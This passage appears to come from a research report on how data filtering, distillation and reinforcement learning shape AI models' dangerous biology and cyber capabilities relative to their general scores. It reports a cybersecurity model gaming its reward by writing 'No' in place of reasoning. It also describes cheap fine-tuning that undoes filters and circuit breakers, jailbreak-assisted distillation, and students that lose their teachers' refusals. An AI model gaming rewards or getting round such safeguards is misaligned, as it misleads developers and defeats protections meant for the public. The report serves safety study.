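| WMDP biology, cloze | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA, guessing a passage's last word | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |
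| Average of the four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Both filtered models score near chance on the cloze questions but remain nine or ten points above chance on multiple choice. Some of that margin probably doesn't reflect knowledge. In a side experiment, O'Brien and colleagues wrote deliberately false biology documents and trained filtered models on them, expecting the scores to fall further, but the scores often rose. False documents can't teach correct facts, and the researchers suspect that biology-related text made the models better at exploiting cues in the questions.

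The general scores barely changed on average. The one large change was a seven-point gain on LAMBADA under the weak filter, and it is hard to see why removing virology would help a model predict the last word of a story. If single training runs can vary that much by chance, the variation could also mask a real loss of a point or two. The strong filter lowered MMLU by 1.7 points, though MMLU includes some virology and biology.

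Even so, the developer's choice of training text did decouple the WMDP scores from the general ones. This counts against the "deep" explanation of the common factor. If that explanation were right, a filter could hardly lower the WMDP scores without also lowering the general ones.

To test whether the knowledge was missing or only hidden, the researchers trained the models further on the threat-related papers themselves, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models stayed behind the unfiltered model throughout. For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This technique trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. At first it lowered WMDP scores about as much as filtering did, but it quickly stopped working under further training, even on harmless Wikipedia text.

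O'Brien and colleagues don't think 10,000 training steps are a great obstacle, since anyone equipped to run a hundred can run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training data may be harder to get. WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and they cover only fairly harmless proxies for dangerous knowledge.

### Anthropic's smaller effect

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic, which filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers trained pairs of models, one on filtered text and one on the same number of unfiltered documents. Filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, which Chen and colleagues describe as a 33% reduction.

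That figure refers to the part of the score above chance. A model that knows nothing still gets 25% on four-choice questions, so the calculation is:

above chance without filtering = 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points

above chance with filtering = 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points

relative loss = (8.7 − 5.8) / 8.7 = 33%

Each accuracy has an uncertainty of 0.4 percentage points. If these are independent standard errors, the relative loss is 33%, with a standard error of about 5 or 6 percentage points. The same calculation for the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* gives a loss of 42% on the multiple-choice questions and 100% on the cloze questions. The two experiments used different filters, questions and models, so these figures don't show which filter was better.

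Scores on MMLU and on the tests of prose and code did not drop significantly at the chosen threshold, though the mathematics results were noisier. When Chen and colleagues lowered the threshold to filter more aggressively, performance fell mainly in ordinary chemistry and biology.

An outsider would struggle to detect a loss of 2.9 points without a matched unfiltered model. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score differed by about that much between two government tests. A developer could filter its data as Anthropic did here without readers being able to tell from a table of scores.

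Anthropic's experiment also suggests that a filter can sort labelled examples accurately and still fail to separate dangerous capability from general capability. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on synthetic documents. A large model working from written instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did best, and a much smaller fine-tuned model came close. Running the large model over the entire training set would have been too expensive, so they had it recheck only the documents that the small one flagged. Filtering this way slightly raised the score on weapons questions, while filtering with the small classifier alone lowered it. They suspect that the combined filter failed because real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

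### Filtering tokens, and what happens as models grow

Removing whole documents discards useful text. If a news report about farming contains one sentence on a disease, a filter must either keep that sentence or discard the whole report. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show any dangerous capability, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while keeping knowledge of biology, a closely related field.

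Rathi and Radford needed to know which tokens in the training data were medical, but no token-level labels existed. Other researchers had already broken down an existing model's internal activity into thousands of interpretable features, and Rathi and Radford picked out 600 that respond to medical content. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, and included neighbouring tokens with a weaker response. Labelling the whole training set this way would have taken too much compute, so they used the labels to train a classifier of 224 million parameters. During pretraining they either let the model read medical tokens without learning to predict them, or replaced those tokens with a blank marker, which worked better.

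A filter causes a tenfold slowdown if the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a tenth of the computation. For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, token removal caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering.

The 7,000-fold figure is a ratio of computation, not of medical knowledge. Prediction improves slowly as computation grows, so a moderate loss of skill corresponds to a very large ratio of computation. Training text in this series grows in proportion to model size, so computation grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. Since √7000 is about 84, the equivalent unfiltered model would have around 21 million parameters. The smallest model that Rathi and Radford trained has 61 million, so the exact multiple seems to depend on extending the trend below that size.

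Exam results are easier to interpret. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and did not affect scores in other subjects. A language model grading free-form answers to common health questions marked those from the token-filtered models correct about a tenth as often as those from the unfiltered model.

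The slowdown grew with model size across the series, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) found the same trend for document filtering from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with only one training run at each of the two largest sizes. The paper suggests that a small model improves on any subject mostly by getting better at language in general, which it can learn from other text. A larger model has already learned the language, so more of what it gains from virology papers is virology.

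If the trend continued, filtering would produce larger residuals in frontier models than in any of these experiments. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend might reverse, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses or from a handful in the prompt. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

The amount of hazardous text that a filter misses matters even in small models. Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted some of their classifier's labels, and a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Roland and colleagues left half their training data unlabelled, so the filter could not remove hazardous text from that half. The filtered model then predicted text on the targeted subjects as well as the unfiltered model had after 85% of its training.

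Roland and colleagues' method avoids the expense of training a separate model for each filter. They add a small module to the network for each sensitive subject and steer most of what the model learns about that subject into its module. With a module switched off, the model performs roughly like one trained without data on that subject. A developer could then sell a model under a single name, with the virology module on for vetted laboratories and off for everyone else. Outsiders would need to know which version they had tested to interpret its residual.

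### Models trained on genomes and proteins

Some biological models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. They can help design proteins or predict what a mutation does, and developers often release their weights. Filtering their training data looks simpler than filtering text because databases record which organism each sequence comes from, so nobody has to judge whether a paragraph is dangerous. Evo 2, a genome model, trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals and plants. The open version of ESM3, a protein model, trained without a large set of viral proteins.

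*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of ESM3 showed that this exclusion made the model much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and little worse elsewhere. The evidence on Evo 2 is less reassuring. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) trained its 7-billion-parameter version further on human viruses and tested it on related viruses left out of that training. After 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one data-centre chip, the model predicted the genome of a left-out species as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its original training. A left-out genus, one level further away in the family tree, was much harder to predict. Predictions improved partially after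 1,000 steps in one virus family, but did not improve significantly after 2,000 steps in another.

Wei and colleagues also looked for knowledge that the filter had failed to keep out. Evo 2's own predictions of mutation effects had a rank correlation of only 0.03 with laboratory measurements. Without training the model further, they fitted a simple formula to its internal activity using a small set of measured mutations. This raised the correlation to 0.16, about what an unfiltered protein model achieves. A similar formula predicted the virulence of influenza strains in mice with a correlation of up to 0.46.

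These results are less alarming than they sound. A correlation of 0.16 is weak, and Wei and colleagues say that the model is not readily exploitable. Llama 3.1, a text model that never trained on DNA sequences, reached about 0.26 on the virulence test with the same procedure, so more than half of Evo 2's 0.46 may have little to do with knowledge of viruses. There is also no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with, so nobody can say how much capability the filter removed.

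Maiwald and colleagues supplied the missing comparison in October 2026, using protein models instead of text models. They trained models based on the ESM-2 design, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. As the unfiltered models grew, their predictions of mutation effects in viral proteins improved by 0.196 in rank correlation. The models trained without any viral proteins improved by 0.071, or 36% as much. On non-viral proteins, the unfiltered and filtered models improved almost equally, by 0.232 and 0.231. The decoupling therefore widened with scale, as it did in the text models.

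The averages combine very different results for different virus families. In the largest model, filtering lowered the correlation by 0.34 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.02 for the influenza family. Retroviruses were also the family that the unfiltered models predicted best. Filtering can only remove what a model would otherwise have learned, so it has little effect where the unfiltered model is already weak. Experiments on small models may therefore understate the effect of filtering on stronger ones.

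When Maiwald and colleagues excluded only some viruses from the training data, the models lost capability mostly on the excluded families. In these models, knowledge of one viral family does not simply follow from knowledge of others, which fits the idea that each skill requires its own training data.

Fine-tuning on the excluded proteins restored the lost performance at every model size. Larger models needed more computation to recover, but even the largest cost less than 80 dollars to fine-tune. Fine-tuning also slightly worsened predictions for non-viral proteins. Most of the excluded sequences are public, so an attacker wouldn't face the difficulty of obtaining data that O'Brien and colleagues count on for text. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, and they stress that a better prediction score is not the same as an ability to cause harm.

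They also estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than 100 dollars, based on the length of the attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran. But O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models were still resistant at the end of that attack, so the estimate is the cost of an attempt that fell short. The cost of a successful attack is unknown, though a well-funded group with suitable data could probably afford it.

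### What a filtered model can still do

Filtering keeps information out of a model's training data, but the model can still use that information when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of threat-related papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking did stop models from using the abstract, so combining it with filtering gave better protection than either alone. Every defence they tried failed when a model was fine-tuned and then asked the questions with the abstract.

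O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper to give a model could also read it without the model. A model that searches for itself and explains what it finds would still save that person some work. A filtered model's residual therefore depends on the test conditions. It may be clearly negative on a closed-book exam and close to zero when the model can search the web, so two careful testers could disagree about whether the model has decoupled.

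A model might also work out an answer from general principles. Many WMDP questions ask for facts that someone had to discover in a laboratory and that a model can't deduce. But when troubleshooting a failed experiment, a model may be able to infer most of the likely causes from ordinary molecular biology. The experiments provide little evidence about this. O'Brien and colleagues did not even train their models to follow instructions, and Roland and colleagues state that they don't know how later training would affect the separation between subjects. None of these experiments applied reasoning reinforcement learning to a filtered text model.

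Maiwald and colleagues trained their filtered 3-billion-parameter protein model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter allowed. Its rank correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, and the filtered one remained 0.091 behind. General training therefore raised the filtered model's dangerous capability without removing the decoupling. This is only a small clue about language models, but if they behave the same way, better reasoning would make a filtered model more dangerous in absolute terms while its residual stayed negative.

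The tests are another weak point. Chen and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues both relied on WMDP, and none of the experiments reports results on the more practical VCT. O'Brien and colleagues also used models that reach only about 50% on the ordinary WMDP biology test, and they say these models lag behind other open models of their size. It is reasonable to guess, but not established, that a frontier model with the same gap in its training data would fail at virology troubleshooting.

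Filtering also works better on knowledge than on behaviour. Other researchers found that removing toxic text from pretraining sometimes made models easier to prompt into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a few documents, while rudeness or a tendency to comply can come from almost anywhere. On this view, a filter can lower a dangerous-capability score, but developers shouldn't expect it to make the model more likely to refuse.

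### Cyber skill is harder to separate

No published experiment appears to have removed cyber knowledge from pretraining and then tested the model on hacking tasks. The closest is by Roland and colleagues, who treated cybersecurity, virology, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp as sensitive subjects. They removed about 40 million tokens of research papers on security, networking and operating systems from the general training text of their 800-million-parameter models, but left in 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code.

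Filtered models became worse at predicting text from the subjects removed from their training data, and this effect grew with model size. The trend across sizes is an average over cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, so it doesn't show the effect on cybersecurity alone. Predicting research papers is also a very different task from breaking into a computer. A model trained on billions of tokens of code but no security papers may still learn how programs handle memory, which is much of what an attacker needs. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that no method may be able to cleanly separate a dangerous skill from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

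Work on other methods of suppressing knowledge suggests that benign and hazardous knowledge do overlap. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a method that marks hazardous text during further training instead of deleting it. General Wikipedia text was enough to preserve the model's other abilities when the method was applied to biology, but for cyber the researchers had to add 4,173 documents from the security field. Without them, the model tended to refuse harmless questions, because benign security knowledge is so close to the hazardous kind.

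Even the questions in WMDP's cyber section mix the two. The researchers behind *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) read a sample of 128 and judged 20 of them harmless, including one about the command that changes a file's permissions. Their model started at 58% on the test. If it kept that accuracy on the 20 harmless questions and guessed on the other 108, it would score

(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 ≈ 30%.

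A perfect cyber filter should therefore leave the score about five points above chance (25%). A filter that lowered the score to chance would also have removed ordinary computing knowledge.

A classifier can find cyber text in a large web collection. *RedSage* (2026) trained one to gather data for a model specialised in cybersecurity, and it picked out about 90 billion tokens from a collection of 15 trillion, or 0.6%. A developer could use the same kind of classifier to remove that text from training data. But this would also remove much text that helps defenders, and the programming knowledge would remain in the other 99.4%.

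A narrower filter needs a definition of offensive text. When Li and colleagues collected cyber documents for WMDP, they had a language model rate each text from 0 to 10. A text counted as offensive only if it gave enough technical detail to carry out an attack, so textbooks and code about attacks didn't count if they lacked that detail. This definition is sensible for a dataset, but a capable model might assemble an attack from the textbooks that remain after filtering.

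Filtering may also be less effective in cyber because results are easy to check. A model with access to a computer can try an exploit, see the error message and try again, so it can work out some of what the filter removed. Filtering may therefore produce smaller residuals in cyber than in biology, but no experiment appears to have tested this.

### What developers disclose

O'Brien and colleagues found in August 2025 that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had publicly mentioned removing harmful content from pretraining data. None gave precise details of what they removed, how much, by what method, or how they checked the result. Rathi and Radford also write that most frontier developers use basic data filtering for safety. "Harmful content" can mean abuse or pornography as well as virology, so we can't conclude from these statements that a developer tried to reduce a dangerous capability.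 Chen and colleagues describe a filtering experiment but don't say whether the same filter was applied to the training data of any released Claude model.

IBM used the antivirus program ClamAV to find and remove malware from its training code, according to its paper *Granite Code Models* (2024). An antivirus scan removes recognised malicious programs, but it leaves explanations of how attacks work and all the ordinary code from which a model could learn to write malware.

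The developers of Evo 2 and open ESM3 disclosed which biological groups they had excluded, which let Wei and colleagues design a test around the Evo 2 exclusion. Nobody can do the same for a large language model whose developer says only that it filtered harmful content. Such a filter can have an effect of only three points, as in Anthropic's pair of models, or remove everything a cloze test measures, as in *Deep Ignorance*. An outsider with only a one-line disclosure would therefore know to lower a predicted biology score, but not by how much.

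## Experiments on training with a stronger model's outputs

Unlike filtering, which removes material from a model's training data, distillation adds material that another model wrote. Distillation can also cause decoupling if the student catches up with its teacher more in general ability than in dangerous skills.

No published experiment appears to have distilled a strong model and then measured the student's general, virology and hacking abilities together. Researchers have mostly tested students on mathematics, code and science questions. Their results show when a skill passes from teacher to student, so they can be used to infer roughly how distillation should affect a residual.

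### Four forms of distillation

In the simplest form, a developer sends the teacher many prompts, saves the answers and fine-tunes the student on them. The developer may also collect reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its final answer. These datasets can be small. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples.

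Both forms give the student only the text that the teacher happened to write. But before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "The patient developed a", a teacher might give 50% to "fever", 20% to "rash" and tiny probabilities to thousands of others. A student trained on these full output probabilities also learns which alternatives were nearly as good. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed*, use this form during pretraining and combine it with ordinary next-token prediction:

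loss = (1 − α) × L_text + α × L_teacher

L_text is the student's error in predicting the real next token, and L_teacher measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The developer balances the two terms with α, which lies between 0 and 1.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempt at a problem, and training moves its probabilities at every token of that attempt towards the teacher's. This corrects the mistakes the student actually makes. A student trained only on the teacher's good answers doesn't learn how to recover from its own bad steps.

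| Form | What the student learns from | Can an outsider do it through an interface? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers | The teacher's finished answers | Yes |
| Reasoning traces | The teacher's working and answers | Partly, because providers often hide or summarise the working |
| Full output probabilities | The teacher's probability for every possible next token | Usually not |
| The student's own attempts | The teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote | Usually not, but the teacher can grade the attempts |

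Anyone who has the teacher's weights can use all four, so these limits apply only to closed teachers. They are also looser than the table suggests. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that students still improved when trained on the summaries that commercial models show in place of their full reasoning. A closed teacher can also grade answers through its interface. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, DeepSeek used Anthropic's Claude to score answers for its own reinforcement learning.

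### Two predictions about dangerous skills

A teacher with good safeguards refuses most requests for help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, so its saved outputs will contain plenty of algebra, ordinary code and office work but very little hazardous material. The coverage prediction is that if a student learns only what its training examples cover, distillation will raise its general score and leave its dangerous skills roughly unchanged.

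The carry-over prediction is that skills learned on harmless topics also help with related dangerous ones. A student model that gets better at debugging large programs should also get better at finding security flaws in them. One that learns to diagnose failed experiments in ordinary cell biology may get better at troubleshooting virology, even if its training data contains nothing about viruses.

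The two predictions differ in how much of the gap to the teacher the student closes. Suppose that the student starts with a general score of G_S, that the teacher has G_T, and that both lie exactly on the trend from general to dangerous capability, which has slope b. If distillation closes a share g of the gap in general ability and a share h of the gap in dangerous capability, then

student's residual = b(h − g)(G_T − G_S).

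Suppose a student scores 140 and its teacher 150 on both general and dangerous capability, with b = 1. If distillation closes 80% of the general gap (g = 0.8) and 50% of the dangerous one (h = 0.5), the student ends up at 148 in general capability and 145 in dangerous capability, with a residual of −3. The student is more dangerous than before distillation, despite the negative residual, because its dangerous capability score rose by five points. Under the coverage prediction, h would be near zero and the residual near −8. Under the carry-over prediction, h would be close to g and the residual close to zero.

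### How far skills spread beyond the examples

Early work supported the coverage prediction. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. The models picked up ChatGPT's confident style, and human raters found their answers about as good as ChatGPT's own. But the models gained little of ChatGPT's knowledge, and they barely improved on tests of factual knowledge and coding unless their training examples covered the same kind of task.

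Those students were weak models trained mostly on short chat answers, so the result may not hold for stronger students and better methods. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, tested a much more effective method. They began with a tiny model and artificial arithmetic problems, whose difficulty they could control through the number of operations. The student learned from its teacher on problems with 11 to 14 operations. On new problems of that length, it achieved 93 to 96% of the teacher's improvement over their common starting point, but on problems with 15 to 17 operations it achieved only 76 to 86%.

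They then used a real teacher, Qwen3-32B, and an 8-billion-parameter student, Qwen3-8B. They trained the student separately on each of three sets of mathematics problems. On two familiar tests, one of school word problems and one of competition problems, the student averaged 99.34% of the teacher's score. On three harder contests, its average score was 3.73% lower than before distillation, a drop of about three points, although the teacher generally outscored the student on such tests.

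In this experiment, "outside the training domain" therefore means harder mathematics, not another subject. Virology is much further from school word problems than a mathematics contest is. Wang and colleagues counted a test as inside the domain only if three specialist models, trained separately by reinforcement learning, all kept more than 97% of the starting score on it. The outside tests are therefore ones on which narrow training had already lowered scores, so other tests might have shown a smaller loss.

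Wang and colleagues removed the loss by replacing a tenth of the school problems with material from a broader collection. The student then beat its starting scores on all five tests. It matched the teacher on two of the contests, by a lenient measure that counts a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds. Since the teacher stayed the same, this suggests that examples missing from the original data caused much of the loss.

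Tasks that combine skills were harder to pass on. The researchers distilled coding and tool use from a stronger teacher, and the student reached 96.6% of the teacher's average on separate tests of the two. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to use both to repair real software, the student rose from 6.63 to 8.05, closing 44% of the gap to the teacher's 9.84. In another run, the student improved at code and at reading long documents, but not on a test of code in long documents. A long cyber attack combines programming, tool use and keeping track of earlier steps, so a student may come close to its teacher in each of these and still be much worse at the attack.

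Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation*, give a reason to doubt that the topics of the training examples alone determine the results. They trained several specialists from the same starting model on the same questions, but with different fine-tuning methods, and some specialists kept more of their general ability than others. Each specialist then generated reasoning on questions in its field, and the researchers kept only complete reasoning that led to the right answer. They trained new student models on equal amounts of this reasoning.

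The students reproduced their teachers' balance between specialist and general skill. Across 27 evaluations of nine specialist-student pairs, the rank correlation between teachers and students was 0.957. When the researchers penalised a specialist for drifting away from the original model, both the specialist and its student kept more general ability. The pattern also held when teacher and student came from different model families. Because the students learned from filtered answers of similar quality, something in how a teacher reasons must affect skills that the questions don't test. However, the evidence is limited to nine pairs and to chemistry, physics and languages.

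Lu and Liu found the most evidence of carry-over. They pretrained students of 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of educational web text, with 24 different teachers supplying full probabilities. They compared each student's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, with that of a student trained on the same text without a teacher. With a teacher of 8 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, perplexity improved by 4.2% on text like the training data and by 8.9% on eleven other collections, which included code, law and biomedicine. A teacher of the same size as the student, trained on the same amount of text, also helped more on the other collections (3.5%) than on text like the training data (1.0%).

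These figures aren't directly comparable with Wang and colleagues' result, though they look like its opposite. Wang and colleagues compared the student with itself before distillation and trained it on a narrow set of problems. Lu and Liu compared their student with one trained without a teacher, and their teachers gave feedback on every token of a broad collection of text. Educational web pages already contain some law and biomedicine, so those subjects were more familiar to their student than contest mathematics is to a model trained on school problems. The gains in practical skill were also small. Exam accuracy improved by at most 4.3% relative to a baseline of about 40%, which is less than two percentage points.

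The experiments suggest that a student's gains spread much better when the teacher's outputs cover many subjects than when they cover a few. There is less evidence on dangerous skills, but Kaunismaa and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* that training an open model on harmless outputs closed about 40% of the gap in hazardous chemistry between it and an unrestricted frontier model. That is more than the subject coverage of the outputs would predict, but less than full transfer.

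### Inherited benchmark knowledge and lost refusals

A student can also inherit its teacher's inflated scores. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, fine-tuned small teachers on the main set of GPQA questions, which includes the Diamond questions they later used for testing. They then trained students on the teachers' answers to unrelated everyday instructions or on the teachers' continuations of number sequences, neither of which contained GPQA questions. Training on the everyday answers raised the four students' average score on GPQA Diamond from 26.3% to 31.1%, and training on the number sequences raised it to 29.4%.

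The result with number sequences is more surprising than the one with everyday answers, but the evidence for it is weaker. A student trained on number sequences from the contaminated teacher gained 3.5 points on GPQA Diamond, while one trained on sequences from a clean teacher, which had never trained on GPQA, gained 2.0. That difference is three of the benchmark's 198 questions. With everyday answers, the contaminated teacher added five points, or ten questions, and the clean teacher added nothing. All the students started close to the 25% expected from guessing.

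The students gained only a fraction of what their teachers had gained. The larger Gemma teacher gained 35 points from training on the benchmark questions, and a student of the same size gained 6.6 points from training on that teacher's everyday answers. The Qwen teacher gained 32 points and its student gained 3.1. The students' gains are still large enough to affect a residual, because they add to the inflation c in the formula from the score tables without adding to true ability. A developer could search its own data for benchmark questions, find none, and publish an inflated score in good faith.

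Mansurov and colleagues also trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a secret trigger. The teachers refused at least 99% of such requests. Students trained on the teachers' text refused at most 3%, while students trained on full probabilities for the everyday instructions refused between 19% and 85.5%. The result suggests that a student trained through an interface may not learn some of its teacher's refusals if its examples include no requests of the kind the teacher refuses, though a secret trigger is more artificial than a normal refusal to discuss weapons. Such a student could be less capable than its teacher at dangerous tasks but more willing to help with them.

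### What is known about distillation in practice

The most detailed public account of who distils from whom is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. The three US security agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy.

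In the advisory, the agencies link DeepSeek to legal work, writing, question answering and agent tasks, and Moonshot to software engineering, mathematics and reinforcement learning. Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun mostly sought coding, reasoning and agent skills, along with customer-service dialogue. Neither virology nor exploit writing is among the skills listed for these five companies. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to develop reasoning. Graphistry's researchers suggested the same two models as teachers for GLM-5.2, which came out in June, but the dates alone don't show that Z.ai used these outputs to train it.

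If the lists are accurate, the companies collected the kind of outputs that the coverage prediction assumes, but there are two complications. A White House memorandum of April 2026, which Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) summarises, alleges that the campaigns used jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get round a model's safeguards, so the companies could have collected answers that the teacher would normally refuse to give. The named teacher also may not have written all the answers, because the agencies advise American companies to send suspected distillers to weaker models without telling them, or to alter the responses.

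Some details of the advisory are also hard to reconcile. It dates the outputs that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list of teachers includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions, but not for the original R1, which it released in January 2025. One of Moonshot's listed teachers, GPT-oss-20b, is an open-weight model that anyone can run without an account.

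China's government rejects the accusations. Shepard (2026) reports in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* that an embassy spokesperson called them a deliberate attack on the country's AI industry, and that none of the six companies immediately responded to requests for comment. A foreign ministry spokesperson quoted in CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* attributed China's progress to self-reliance. In private, the two governments seem to disagree less about whether distillation takes place. A US official told Reuters that at talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft.

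The dispute over how much of the Chinese models' ability comes from distillation matters more for residuals. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap with American models has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Settling the question would take a comparison of the same model trained with and without American outputs, and neither side has published one. Anthropic alleges that three Chinese laboratories had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, over 13 million of them by MiniMax, but nobody outside these companies knows how many ended up in training data or what they added.

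The White House memorandum comes closer to claiming decoupling, saying that distilled models perform comparably to the originals on select benchmarks but don't fully reproduce them. The evidence from released models is mixed. The Decoder suggests that distillation on general knowledge, programming and agent work may explain Kimi K3's weak cyber results, while Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspects that Moonshot tuned the model to benchmarks. GLM-5.2 seems slightly stronger in cyber than overall, since CAISI (2026) compares its overall ability to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber ability to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

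### The residual to expect from distillation

The formula for the student's residual assumed that the teacher lay on the trend and that the student's published score was accurate. If the teacher's own residual is r_T and the student's general score is inflated by c, it becomes

student's residual = b(h − g)(G_T − G_S) + h·r_T − bc.

For a student trained through an interface on mathematics, code and office work, the residual is most likely negative. The general benchmarks test the skills the developer collected outputs for, so g should be larger than h, and any inherited benchmark knowledge lowers the residual further. In the earlier example, two points of inflation would raise the published general score from 148 to 150 and lower the residual from −3 to −5.

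The effect should be larger in biology than in cyber. Software engineering is one of the skills the companies allegedly sought most, and it is close to hacking. Virology is far from anything on the lists, so a student model's knowledge of it will come mainly from its own pretraining. Within cyber, the residual should be more negative on long attacks than on short puzzles, because combined skills passed poorly to the student in Wang and colleagues' experiments. GLM-5.2's weaker results on AISI's cyber ranges fit this, but they may have causes unrelated to distillation.

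The residual should be close to zero when the teacher's outputs cover most subjects. A company that distils its own large model into a smaller one is in the best position to achieve this, because it can use the teacher's full output probabilities, choose any prompts, and use a version of the teacher from before it was trained to refuse.

A student can have a positive residual if its teacher is unusually strong in a dangerous field. Suppose a teacher lies five points above the trend in cyber, and distillation closes 80% of the student's gap to it in both general and cyber capability. A student that started on the trend will then lie four points above it. Tu and colleagues' results make this plausible, but they tested specialists in harmless subjects, and a teacher's refusals would probably keep h lower for hacking.

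These results all describe a student model immediately after distillation. If the developer then trains the student on the missing skill, a negative residual can disappear or become positive. This may have happened when Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks.

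## Experiments on reinforcement learning and specialised post-training

Reinforcement learning requires only a way to tell a model's good attempts from its bad ones, whereas distillation depends on a teacher model's outputs.

### What the reward can check

*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version of reasoning reinforcement learning, used at Cisco to train a cybersecurity model. The model writes five answers to each prompt, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm compares each reward with the average for the five. If two answers are right, the average is 0.4, so the right answers score 0.6 above it and the wrong ones 0.4 below. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all five answers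 are wrong, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the method works only on problems that the model already solves some of the time.

A model learns whatever earns the reward, which may not be what the developer wanted. Cisco's program checked only the final answer, and in early runs the model stopped reasoning and wrote something like "No" in the reasoning section. Yang and colleagues had to add a penalty for empty or repetitive reasoning.

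In *How Does Claude 4 Think?* (2025), Sholto Douglas of Anthropic told Patel that reinforcement learning can give a language model expert reliability with the right feedback, but that this had been shown conclusively only in competitive programming and mathematics. Exploits are also easy to check, and partial progress, such as causing a crash, can earn partial reward. Laboratory skill is slow to test, and people learn it mostly by doing the work and rarely write it down. These differences support the prediction that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks carries over strongly to hacking and weakly to laboratory biology.

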